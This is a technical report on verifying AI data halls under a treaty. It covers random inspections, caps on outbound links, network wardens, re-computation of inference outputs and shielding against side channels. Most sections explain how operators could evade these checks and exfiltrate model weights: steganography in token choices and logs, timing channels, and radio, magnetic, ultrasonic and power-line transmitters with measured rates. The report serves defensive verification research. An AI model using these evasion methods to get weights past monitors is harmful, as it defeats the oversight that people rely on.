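Inspectors can't take apart every server after each round of repairs, but they can pick some at random. If 1 percent of parts are bad, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad part. This follows from the formula behind Cankaya's spot checks of network records, P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of bad parts and *n* is the number of checks.

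The number of checks rises quickly as bad parts become rarer. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in a hall of 100,000 accelerators, inspectors would need roughly these samples:

| Bad accelerators | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 500 | 600 |
| 50 | 5,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

These figures hold only if an inspector always recognizes a bad part. If the inspector recognizes only half of them, 300 checks of a hall with 1 percent bad parts give a 78 percent chance of finding one, and getting back to 95 percent takes about 600 checks. Inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves, after the repairs are finished, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could put the altered parts somewhere else.

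The repair log makes sampling more efficient. Suppose the operator uses a repair to install one altered accelerator. Inspectors who check 500 accelerators from the whole hall have a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. If they check 500 of the 5,000 that technicians replaced that year, the chance rises to 10 percent. Narrowing the sample this way works only if the seals and cameras show that nobody opened any other servers. Inspectors should also favor servers with a long history of faults, since technicians could use that history as an excuse to open the same machine repeatedly.

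The total number of repairs is a weaker clue. In a hall that reports only real repairs, a monthly count of about 410 replacements would vary by about 20 through chance alone, so an operator could add 20 false repairs without standing out. With swings as large as those in Meta's clusters, an operator could hide many more.

Sampling is nearly useless when a single part is enough to get data out of the hall, such as a network card with a hidden transmitter or a drive that a technician uses to carry out model weights. The drive may also be gone before the inspectors choose their sample. The verifier would therefore have to check every network device, network tap and storage drive each time somebody installed, moved or removed one. At the failure rates in Meta's 32,000-GPU job and Alibaba's network, replacing drives, switches and links would add only a handful of these checks a day, but cleaning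 and reseating cables would add more.

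## Engineering limits on the data links into and out of a hall

An optical fiber can carry model weights out of a hall much faster than a thief can carry them out on a drive. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) describes a simulated 1,000-kilometer link in which one wavelength of light in one fiber carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second. At that speed, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights could be sent out in about ten seconds. The verifier therefore has to know about every fiber, and the operator has to accept limits on the ones that stay in use.

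### What has to cross the links

A hall that serves the public receives users' requests and sends back answers all day. Training data and new software also come in, usually in large batches. Error logs and performance readings go out so that engineers elsewhere can find faults, and copies of models go to other sites. Cankaya notes in the system overview that much of the traffic on a front-end link is unrelated to training or running a model, and lists the mix of traffic as an open research question.

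A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token takes about two bytes. But chat services often send each token as soon as the model produces it, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). Any part of the formatting that the operator can vary freely could carry a hidden message.

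A thief could hide pieces of a model in the hall's logs. If each of 100,000 accelerators reported 100 bytes of temperatures, fan speeds and error counts every second, the hall would send out 80 megabits per second. Nobody can check afterwards whether a fan ran at 9,212 revolutions per minute, so the thief could replace the last digits with stolen data. Cankaya and colleagues would rely on rules to limit how much uncheckable data may leave. An operator could also keep detailed logs in the hall and send out a short daily summary.

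Backups contain the weights, so neither their size nor their contents would distinguish a backup from a theft. The simplest rule would be to keep backups inside the hall or send them only to another monitored hall.

### Counting fibers and sending data one way

One cable can hold hundreds of fibers, so inspectors would have to count the individual fibers and trace each one to a declared piece of equipment. Test instruments can send a pulse of light down a fiber and time the reflections, which shows how long the fiber is and where it joins another. The operator would then cut or cap the unused fibers, and inspectors would seal the caps. These measures don't cover paths outside the declared cables, such as radio signals.

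Some of the remaining links need to carry data in only one direction, so they can be data diodes, which physically cannot carry data back. In the version Cankaya describes, the sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The operator can also monitor both ends through splitters, pieces of fused glass fiber that divide a beam of light in two, and would see any signal going the wrong way.

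Diodes suit training data and software updates. Ordinary internet software waits for confirmation that each piece of data has arrived, which a diode blocks, so the operator would need software that sends enough redundant data to make up for losses. A hall that spends months training one model could receive nearly everything through a diode and send out very little, but a hall that has to send answers to users can't work this way.

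### How long it takes to move a model

An egress cap is a physical limit on how much data can leave per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on text compression, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The cap is therefore useful even if the verifier hasn't anticipated the attack.

A trillion 8-bit weights come to 8 × 10^12 bits. A thief could compress them before sending them out. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per weight is feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage.

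| Outbound speed | Time at 8 bits per weight | Time at 1 bit per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days |
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | 6 years |

With uploads limited to 5 kilobits per second, the model would be obsolete long before a thief had copied all of it. At 1 megabit per second, the defenders would have weeks or months to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defenses. The limits are also easy to inspect if the operator sets them by using equipment that cannot transmit any faster.

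However, a cap also limits legitimate work. Suppose each of 100,000 accelerators produces 1,000 tokens per second. At 16 bits per token, the answers come to 1.6 gigabits per second before any formatting. A link that fast could carry the trillion weights out in about 1.4 hours if nobody checked the content. A cap of 1 megabit per second would be safe enough, but it would carry only the text from 63 of the accelerators.

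Compressing the answers lets the operator set a lower cap, which slows a theft. Scher and Thiergart expect that text could shrink to less than one bit per token. At one bit, the operator could lower the cap to 100 megabits per second, and the theft would take 22 hours, which is still not much time to discover and stop it.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter arrangement in which the most capable models would answer only short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, and the gateway would write the full reply to the user. The strongest model's weights could then be kept behind a very low data cap. This would work when a few bits of advice are enough to improve the weaker model's answer, but not when a user needs a long program that only the stronger model can write.

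### Taps and wardens

If traffic volume must be high, the verifier must be able to check the content without reading it. Cankaya's network taps, which send out only hashes, are meant for this. Cankaya and colleagues work out how two rival states could use such a tap when neither trusts the other's electronics.

The verifier's device computes the hashes and sends them out over a fiber. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that fiber, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sent nothing else. The operator's equipment then re-sends the hashes on a fixed schedule, to remove any signal the verifier's device might have hidden in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator didn't change the hashes. The tap sits inside the point where the hall decrypts incoming traffic and encrypts outgoing traffic, because otherwise it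 would record only encrypted data.

Hashes do not stop a signal hidden in how the traffic is sent. Each internet packet has a header with fields such as port numbers and a starting sequence number, and the sender can choose some of them. A device called an active warden overwrites these fields before the packet leaves. It can set unused padding to zero, but sequence numbers have to stay unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. If either side chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them. So each side commits to a number in advance, then both reveal their numbers at the same time and combine them, so neither can control the result.

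The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a schedule. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that with a 10-millisecond buffer on a 100-gigabit link, an operator could still signal about 19 bits per window by varying the number of packets. At that rate, 1,900 bits per second, sending the trillion weights would take more than 130 years. An operator could send far more through the order of packets from different connections, so the warden would have to fix that order and the number of packets for each connection. An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in where each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates a hall of 200,000 GPUs would leak only about a kilobit per day this way.

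Nobody has yet built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya describes the most advanced existing warden as a reprogrammed network switch, and thinks a treaty would probably need a warden built into simpler, purpose-made hardware.

### Re-computing the answers

After the warden has cleaned the headers, the best place to hide data is in the words of the answers. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content is called steganography. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one at random using those probabilities. Often several tokens are reasonable, so a thief who controls the server can choose among them to encode pieces of the weights, and the answer will still read normally.

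The remedy is to repeat the calculation. In the scheme proposed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the server logs the seed, the number from which it generates its random choices. A trusted server later takes a random sample of answers and reruns the model with the same request and seed for each. It should pick the same tokens, so a substituted token shows up as a mismatch. Checking an answer takes less server time than generating it, because the trusted server can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

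Honest servers don't always match either, because accelerators round off numbers as they add them, and adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 percent of tokens were open to such changes, so their method tolerates mismatches that rounding could plausibly explain. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this left a thief with less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, making a theft more than 200 times slower.

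Whether that is slow enough depends on the size of the hall. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, the hall of 100,000 accelerators would leak up to 10 megabits per second, and stealing the trillion weights would take nine days instead of 1.4 hours. For a hall with twice as many accelerators, each producing tokens twice as fast, they calculate that the leak would reach 40 megabits per second and the theft would take less than three days. Both estimates are for the worst case, in which every accelerator is busy and the thief controls every answer.

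Under a treaty, the worst case is more realistic than it sounds. Rinberg and colleagues wanted to protect a company from an intruder on its server, and they assume that the company's logs and checking software can be trusted. But an operator who wants to cheat the verifier controls every server in the hall, so the checks would have to run in something like Cankaya's isolated room, where each side has its own computers.

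The newest results separate thieves who know the seed from those who don't. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up evidence over many answers instead of judging each token alone. It looks for mismatches where the choice was not close, since rounding rarely explains those. Each suspicious answer raises a running score and each normal one lowers it. An alarm sounds when the score passes 200. The monitor is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, however long it runs, as long as the honest traffic doesn't change.

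Against a thief who didn't know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the 2025 method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it flagged nearly every honest stream and missed this attack completely. Rinberg and colleagues had left users to decide how to combine the results for individual tokens, so this tests only one way to use their method.

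A thief who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where they look like rounding. An operator running its own servers would know the seed. The table shows the fastest such leak tested on each model. The last column applies the same rate to the trillion-weight model and the hall of 100,000 accelerators.

| Model tested | Hidden bits per token | Streams flagged within 250 answers | Time to leak a trillion weights |
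|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% | 26 days |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% | 20 days |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% | 20 days |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% | 30 days |

The two models that helped hide the thief's leaks use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. Their honest answers had three to four times as many mismatches as those of the other two models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. A verifier who checked more than 250 answers might catch these leaks too, but only if the leaks caused suspicious mismatches more often than the monitor allows for honest traffic.

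### Removing the excuse of rounding

It would be better to have no unexplained mismatches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the rounding is mostly not random. Calculations repeated on the same type of Nvidia GPU with the same software and settings agreed to the last bit. The exception was a routine for some compressed models that adds partial results in whatever order they finish, and an operator could agree not to use it. The only condition that changes constantly is how many requests the GPU processes together, which the operator can log as a single number for each step.

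The verifier may not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces each rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs, and checked it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. A verifier could run such a program on processors made in its own country. Another option is to use only whole-number arithmetic, which gives identical results everywhere. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that, in any such check, repeating every calculation would take as much computing as the original work, so the verifier has to take samples.

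Rechecking a small sample of answers is enough to catch the theft of a large model. If each answer has 500 tokens and the thief uses all 16 bits of each token, an answer can carry 8,000 bits, and the trillion weights need a billion altered answers. The hall produces about 17 billion answers a day. A verifier who rechecks one in a million would do about 17,000 checks a day and would recheck about 1,000 of the altered answers. On average, the thief would have 0.1 percent of the weights when the verifier found the first altered answer. Putting less data in each answer would not help the thief, because it would mean altering more answers.

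The checks have to happen quickly to prevent the theft, because stealing the whole model at full speed would take only 1.4 hours. Checks made a month later would still deter an operator who fears being caught. They would do little against the theft of a password or a short formula, which might need only one altered answer.

Re-computation also can't detect a model that leaks secrets by design. If an operator trained the declared model to output a file in response to a certain phrase, the trusted server would output the same file, and the two answers would match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case. To catch it, the verifier would need to examine the content of the answers as well as whether they match.

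### The cap in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft avoids much of this difficulty by not serving the public from the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind an AI company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. The weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that the weights stay safe even if other defenses fail unnoticed.

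The draft leaves companies to choose a bandwidth limit based on the size of the model and the attackers they fear. Thiergart and colleagues say the approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that companies need other controls if it isn't. To save bandwidth, a company could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or have the model send out a plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. That fits research better than a chat service with millions of users.

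The cap causes more trouble when a company trains one model at several sites. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Data too large to send under the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make training across sites infeasible. They speculate that sites could train by exchanging updates by courier once a day. The drives would also need an exception to the rule that no storage leaves a sealed hall intact.

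### Training with less communication

In conventional training, the accelerators exchange corrections after every step, which takes far more bandwidth than most links between cities can offer. DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Sites that average every 500 steps communicate 500 times less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that combining the copies loses some quality.

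The method now works between distant sites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training across sites, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a variant that spends less time waiting for data and copes better with failed connections. Its results were comparable to DiLoCo's, and in some cases nearly identical.

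The updates can also be small. In Reddy's simulations, a tiny model trained to completion needed about 5 bits for each value in an update, while a language model with 70 million weights needed only 1 bit early in its training. Sites could also miss about 2 percent of the exchanges with little harm to training. How much precision a large language model needs late in training is still unknown.

At 5 bits per value, an update for a trillion-weight model is 5 × 10^12 bits. Sending it would take 58 days under a cap of 1 megabit per second, so a low cap prevents this kind of training. It would take 52 minutes over the 1.6-gigabit link of a hall that serves the public, but the operator would have to disguise each update as 625 million altered answers to users, which re-computation should detect. Updates coming into the hall are harder to stop because they could be hidden in users' requests. Cankaya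 and colleagues leave requests unrestricted, since people can type whatever they like. However, a hall that can only receive updates can't contribute its own work to the shared model.

### Slow links between groups of chips

A verifier might also want to prevent a large training run inside one hall while still allowing its models to answer questions. Scher and Thiergart intend their slow links between pods to do this. They base their numbers on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. During its training, each group of 128 GPUs completed a step every 6.2 seconds and had to send and receive a 16-bit correction for every weight.

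| Traffic for a pod of 128 GPUs, each way | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 megabytes |
| Proposed limit (1 megabit per second) | 125 kilobytes |
| Text, at a generous estimate | 85 kilobytes |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 1.5 million. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction in the data exchanged because researchers had already made exchanges about 100 times less frequent and, in separate experiments, about 100 times smaller. Their limit would still make such training roughly 100 times slower. They also considered splitting the model's layers among the pods, so that the pods exchange intermediate results instead of corrections. Training this way would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training, even with 100-fold compression.

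The limit still holds against the newer results. Suppose a cheater exchanges updates every 500 steps at 1 bit per value, an 8,000-fold saving that is still within the allowance. An update for Llama 3.1 would take 4.7 days to cross the link, while the pod would finish its 500 steps in 52 minutes. The cheater would have to train for about 65,000 steps between exchanges to keep the pods busy. At 5 bits per value, the update would take 23 days to cross. Decoupled DiLoCo's slowest links were 2,000 times faster than the proposed limit, so it is more of a threat to rules about separate sites than to this limit.

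Loading models into the pods is a weaker point. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that allows full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a pod could send a complete set of uncompressed corrections in 16 seconds, so even a one-minute window would be long enough for a secret exchange. The pods would have done nearly 28,000 steps since the last exchange, far more than the 500 that researchers had tested on a small model, and the result might be poor. A data diode would close this gap, because pods need full speed only to receive models.

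The diode wouldn't help if the pods contributed to training by writing text. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may come to use most of their training computation to have models write training data for other models. The pods could write this text at full speed and send it over the slow link as ordinary answers. One unrestricted cluster could then train on it and return an improved model through the next loading window. The verifier would see pods doing permitted work over permitted links, and would have to find out where the text went.

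## Laboratory measurements: data leaking through walls, cables and pipes

A limit on a hall's network links is useful only if data can't get out some other way. Computers give off radio waves, sound, heat and magnetic fields, and researchers have used all of these to send data from machines with no network connection. Power cables and cooling pipes can carry signals too. Governments have worried for decades about such leaks from the buildings where they keep secrets, but the opponent in those cases is different from the one in an AI treaty.

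### What a SCIF requires

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) includes the walls, floor, ceiling, doors, windows, ducts and pipes in a SCIF's perimeter. The basic wall has three layers of gypsum board with sound insulation between them. It runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb over it through the space above a false ceiling.

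The site has one main door, with an approved combination lock. Emergency exits have no outside handle and an alarm that is always on. A vent larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of letter paper, generally needs steel bars or a grille, and a hatch for inspecting them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, or within 5 if the staff leave secrets outside safes and the site has no other layers of security. The manual also restricts phones and other portable devices that can record.

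Most of these rules are meant to stop people from breaking in or overhearing conversations. Builders add radio shielding only when a government specialist in stray signals calls for it. The specialist may also tell builders to ground metal pipes or to insert a section of pipe that doesn't conduct electricity.

Older rooms often need work to meet the rules. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that every SCIF in the United States meet them by the end of 2028. That gave the US government almost four years to upgrade rooms it already controls.

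### What TEMPEST adds

TEMPEST is the code name for US and allied standards against stray signals. In 1985, Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone outside a building could pick up radio waves from a computer monitor and reconstruct the picture. Intelligence agencies already knew this, according to Cankaya's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (MIRI, 2026). The NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) replaced a version from 1964.

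The NSA specification requires shielding of up to 100 decibels. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of it. To achieve this, builders need to enclose all six sides of the room in metal, with special doors, filters on the power lines, and treated openings for air, water and fiber.

Ordinary SCIF shielding is much weaker. The In Compliance Magazine article *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* describes it as a layer of foil between sheets of wallboard. The screws that hold the second sheet puncture the foil, and most pipes and cables pass through the wall untreated. An employee of ETS-Lindgren, which sells the stronger kind of shielding, wrote the article, but the SCIF manual supports its basic point. The manual leaves radio protection to the specialist's judgment, so a data hall could meet the SCIF rules and still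 leak radio signals.

### The SL5 draft's rules for AI buildings

Thiergart and colleagues would put protected AI systems in rooms that follow a subset of the SCIF rules, with TEMPEST measures in the design from the start. The walls would block radio, and equipment on the power supply would stop outsiders from learning about the work by analyzing the power lines. The rooms would have no windows unless a safety code required them. All equipment would be wired, and staff would remove or disable any wireless parts.

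Racks that handle the most sensitive models would also have their own shielded enclosures, built to the NSA specification. Cables carrying traffic from these racks out of the secure area would run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the traffic was encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

The draft does not resolve how much shielding the racks need, or how to isolate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several secure areas share. These questions are difficult for an AI facility because a rack that uses 140 kilowatts needs thick power cables and a large flow of coolant, and every opening for them is a possible weakness in the shield.

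The draft would need two changes for use in a treaty. It bans cameras and microphones from secure areas, but a foreign verifier would want cameras close enough to read serial numbers. It also lets the company's own security chief certify the building, which would not reassure a rival government.

### When the owner wants the leak

SCIF and TEMPEST rules protect an owner who wants to keep secrets from outsiders. That owner chooses trustworthy equipment and wants to repair any hole in the shield. Under a treaty, the verifier has to stop the owner from secretly communicating with the machines inside. The owner could order servers with built-in transmitters, put a receiver behind the wall and leave a gap in the shielding between them. Tests for accidental signals might miss a transmitter that stays silent until the inspectors leave.

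In other ways, the verifier has an easier job. A SCIF has to stop nearly all leaks, because even at 133 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about two seconds. A verifier who wants to prevent large training runs or the theft of a whole model can tolerate slow leaks. The operator also has to avoid being caught, so finding one hidden transmitter may be enough to end the scheme.

Cankaya writes that most existing products are designed for near-zero leakage, and considers TEMPEST-grade SCIFs unsuitable for mass deployment. Such SCIFs make more sense for the isolated checking room, where even a few leaked bits could matter. That room might hold as few as three racks, so the parties could afford to protect it much more heavily than the rest of the hall.

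### Radio and magnetic leaks

Most published experiments assume that a spy has put malicious software on an ordinary computer. The fastest radio leak came from a computer's memory. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos used software that needed no special privileges to send 300,000 bits per second to a nearby receiver, with an error rate below 1 percent. They still reached 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimeters of concrete. The signal carried about 3 meters from a computer in a metal case and more than 8 meters from one with a glass panel.

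Other methods performed worse. *RAMBO* (2024), which also used signals from memory, reached hundreds of bits per second. When Zhan and colleagues tested an earlier method through concrete, it got 38 to 50 percent of the bits wrong, and 50 percent is no better than guessing. A verifier should therefore check the error rate before worrying about a method claimed to work through walls.

In *NoiseHopper*, a small embedded chip sent 100,000 bits per second over about 5.5 meters, using a signal that resembled ordinary radio noise. The chip could also transmit through a 15-centimeter wall. Fans, pumps and power supplies often contain similar chips, so inspectors need to check these as well as the computers.

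The receiver can be equally ordinary. Guri showed in *COVID-bit* (2022) that a phone or laptop with a $1 antenna could pick up a signal from at least 2 meters away. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) showed that standard LoRa gateways could receive signals from video cables. These gateways collect data from low-power wireless sensors and are used around the world, so an inspector who found one outside the hall might not be suspicious.

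Metal without gaps blocks all of these faster radio signals well, but it does much less to stop slowly changing magnetic fields. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) sent more than 133 bits per second from three models of consumer GPU to a magnetic sensor that cost about $3. Their method also worked through a 25-centimeter concrete wall and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. *ODINI* (2018), an earlier magnetic method, reached 40 bits per second at 1.5 meters through such a cage, according to MIRI.

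Only slowly changing fields can get through metal, and they can't carry much data. MIRI cites a measurement in which fields below 200 hertz passed through a centimeter of copper and their strength varied little with frequency, while the copper completely blocked fields at 100 kilohertz. At 133 bits per second, one GPU would need about 1,900 years to send a trillion 8-bit weights. Heat carries data even more slowly. Zhan and colleagues list a method that sent 8 bits an hour.

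### Sound, power lines and cooling water

*Fansmitter* (2016) sent signals through the noise of a computer's cooling fans, and *PowerHammer* (2018) sent them down a power line by varying the load on a processor. Both needed only ordinary computer hardware to transmit. MIRI also collected experiments with purpose-built transmitters. Jiang and Wright (2017) sent ultrasound through air, Lawry and colleagues (2013) through steel, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) through aluminum. Pereira and colleagues (2023) sent it through two steel plates with fluid between them, and Chakraborty and colleagues through layers of steel and water.

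| Path | Transmitter | Bits per second | Distance and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Cooling fans | 0.25 | People nearby may notice the odd noise |
| Air | Ultrasonic devices | 800,000 | 0.7 meters |
| Air | Ultrasonic devices | 180,000 | 6 meters |
| Steel | Ultrasonic devices | 17.4 million | Through 63.5 millimeters |
| Aluminum | Ultrasonic devices | 2 million | Through 50 millimeters |
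| Steel and fluid | Ultrasonic devices | 19,200 | Two 5-millimeter plates, 100 millimeters apart |
| Steel and water | Ultrasonic devices | 4 million | Across the layers, not along a pipe |
| Power line | Ordinary processor | 1,000 | Receiver on the building's wiring or main panel |
| Power line | Household power-line modem | Several million | Needs a modem at each end |

The special ultrasonic devices sent data through air more than three million times as fast as the fans did. A company worried about malicious software could reasonably ignore sound, but a verifier can't, because the operator could have installed such devices.

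In the tests on steel and aluminum, the researchers attached their devices with gel to clean, flat surfaces and sent the signal through a few centimeters. A signal crossing a hall through painted racks, bolts and concrete would probably be much weaker. The data rate was lower through two plates and fluid, which suggests how much a more complicated path can reduce the speed.

The evidence is weakest for cooling water, because the water experiment did not send sound along a pipe. Water can also carry an electrical signal. MIRI calculates that a 2-meter column of treated coolant could carry hundreds of thousands of bits per second this way, but calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate that nobody has independently verified. Measuring a working coolant loop would be inexpensive and would remove much of the uncertainty.

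An operator could also send hidden data through optical fibers whose locations the verifier knows, using an extra color of light or small changes to the timing of pulses. A fiber can also pick up vibrations along its length. Commercial systems do this over kilometers, and MIRI expects that optimized hardware could receive millions of bits per second this way.

### How noise limits a leak

A verifier can limit a leak without knowing how the transmitter works. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably through a noisy channel:

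C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum number of bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width of the available frequency range, in hertz. S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. A wider range lets the sender change the signal more often, and less noise lets the receiver distinguish more signal levels. Better equipment can get closer to C but can't exceed it.

Suppose a cheater can use 1 gigahertz of radio frequencies, or 10^9 hertz, and the verifier wants to allow no more than 1,000 bits per second. Then

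log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 / 10^9 = 10^−6,

so S/N = 2^(10^−6) − 1, or about 6.9 × 10^−7. The noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. In decibels, the ratio is 10 × log₁₀(6.9 × 10^−7), or about −62, which means that the signal must be 62 decibels below the noise.

The NSA's 100 decibels of shielding would achieve this for any signal up to 38 decibels above the noise without shielding. An enclosure with large openings for power and cooling would block less of the signal, so the verifier might also have to add noise.

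The same formula shows why power cables are hard to protect. Filters can block high frequencies, but commercial ones typically let through frequencies up to several kilohertz, because filtering closer to the frequency of the power supply would waste too much power. With 10 kilohertz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, a cable can carry at most 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit rises to about 67,000. MIRI counts 64 power cables in a group of eight AI racks, so together they could carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second despite the filters.

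### MIRI's design

MIRI proposes a defense that operators could add to existing halls. It would enclose groups of eight racks, each with 72 GPUs, and limit leaks to a few kilobits per second. Aiming for a low rate instead of zero makes the equipment much cheaper, and the verifier can combine several imperfect defenses.

| Path | Main defenses |
|---|---|
| Radio | Sheet metal around the group and between racks; jammers that transmit noise; receivers that listen for hidden signals |
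| Sound in air | The same metal; bends in the ducts; artificial noise |
| Sound in solids | Air gaps between racks; mounts that absorb vibration |
| Power cables | Filters; artificial noise at the frequencies the filters let through |
| Cooling water | A gap where the water falls through air into a grounded tank |
| Declared fibers | Equipment that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, removing anything hidden in the light |
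| Holes drilled from below | A tempered glass plate under each rack that shatters if someone drills into it |

Very little signal would pass through the metal. At the radio frequency of the fastest leak from computer memory, a millimeter of steel would in theory weaken the signal by more than 1,000 decibels. Signals would escape through the doors and the openings for air, water and cables, so each opening would have at least two right-angle bends. The transparent tank would also let inspectors see any cable run through the coolant pipe. But coolant loops in AI racks are normally closed, so an operator would probably need extra pumps and a way to keep the water clean.

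The verifier's equipment would jam hidden signals by transmitting noise that the operator couldn't predict. The verifier would still have to listen for those signals. It could do this by switching the jammer off too briefly for a hidden transmitter to react, or by subtracting the known noise from what the receiver picks up. Ordinary radios have already reduced such noise by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000.

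If the jammer is inside the metal enclosure, the metal weakens the noise as much as it weakens an outgoing signal, so the ratio between them stays the same until other noise outside becomes significant. Metal and jamming work better together against an incoming signal, because the metal weakens the signal before it meets the noise.

Inspectors would look for antennas and ultrasonic devices, which have no legitimate use in an AI server. They could compare X-rays of components with images of genuine parts and take a random sample of servers to a laboratory. Cankaya is unsure whether inspectors would have the advantage over a very capable state, even with a destructive search.

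### The price and the weak points

MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the hardware cost, or $60 to $260 per GPU. The upper figure would use about half of Cankaya's ideal budget of 1 percent, before the verifier paid for any network taps or cameras.

The steel sheets would cost only a few hundred dollars per group, before fabrication. Power filters are probably the largest expense, and their price is uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them by hand to order. For the low estimate of filter costs, Cankaya doubled the total cost of the main parts to allow for assembly and testing. The whole estimate assumes production for AI clusters worldwide.

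It also leaves out guards and destructive inspections. Destroying ten racks would cost $40 million each time, enough to buy the equipment for at least 260 groups. Inspectors could save most of that money by destroying only the components where something could be hidden most easily.

The technical case is based on three weeks of research, without a prototype. Cankaya later listed jamming, cheap power filters and enclosures for mass production as remaining engineering problems. The study also doesn't address the legality of jamming, and jammers would violate the SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices. For an emergency, Cankaya advises protecting against radio and power-line leaks first. This fits the measurements, because those were the fastest leaks from unmodified hardware apart from light signals, which an opaque wall stops.

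Opening the enclosure for repairs would interrupt the protection. During a 90-minute part swap, the fastest memory leak could send out about 200 megabytes if the jammers failed to stop it. To prevent this, the operator could shut down all eight racks before opening the enclosure. With 14 repairs a day in a hall of 100,000 GPUs, this would leave about 0.5 percent of the hall idle on average, an acceptable loss.

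Small leaks also add up. The same hall would have about 174 groups of racks. If each leaked 5 kilobits per second, a cheater who combined the leaks would get 870 kilobits per second and could steal a trillion 8-bit weights in about three and a half months. The verifier would therefore need to limit the hall's total leakage or add a second shield at the building's outer wall.

A limit of a few kilobits per second would also not prevent every forbidden use. MIRI considers such a rate useless for conventional training across several groups and nearly useless for running a model secretly. But at 16 bits per token, 5 kilobits per second is enough to send out about 27 million tokens of text a day, and an operator who wanted secret answers from an approved model could do a great deal with that.

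## Calculations: what a sealed hall can compute unseen

Even if inspectors watch every door, dock and fiber, and hidden leaks amount to only a few kilobits per second, the operator can still train a forbidden model, because these controls limit only what enters and leaves the hall. A cheater at an enrichment plant has to bring in an extra cylinder of uranium, but a data hall already has the chips and electricity for legitimate use, and often the data too.

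### A month's work for 100,000 accelerators

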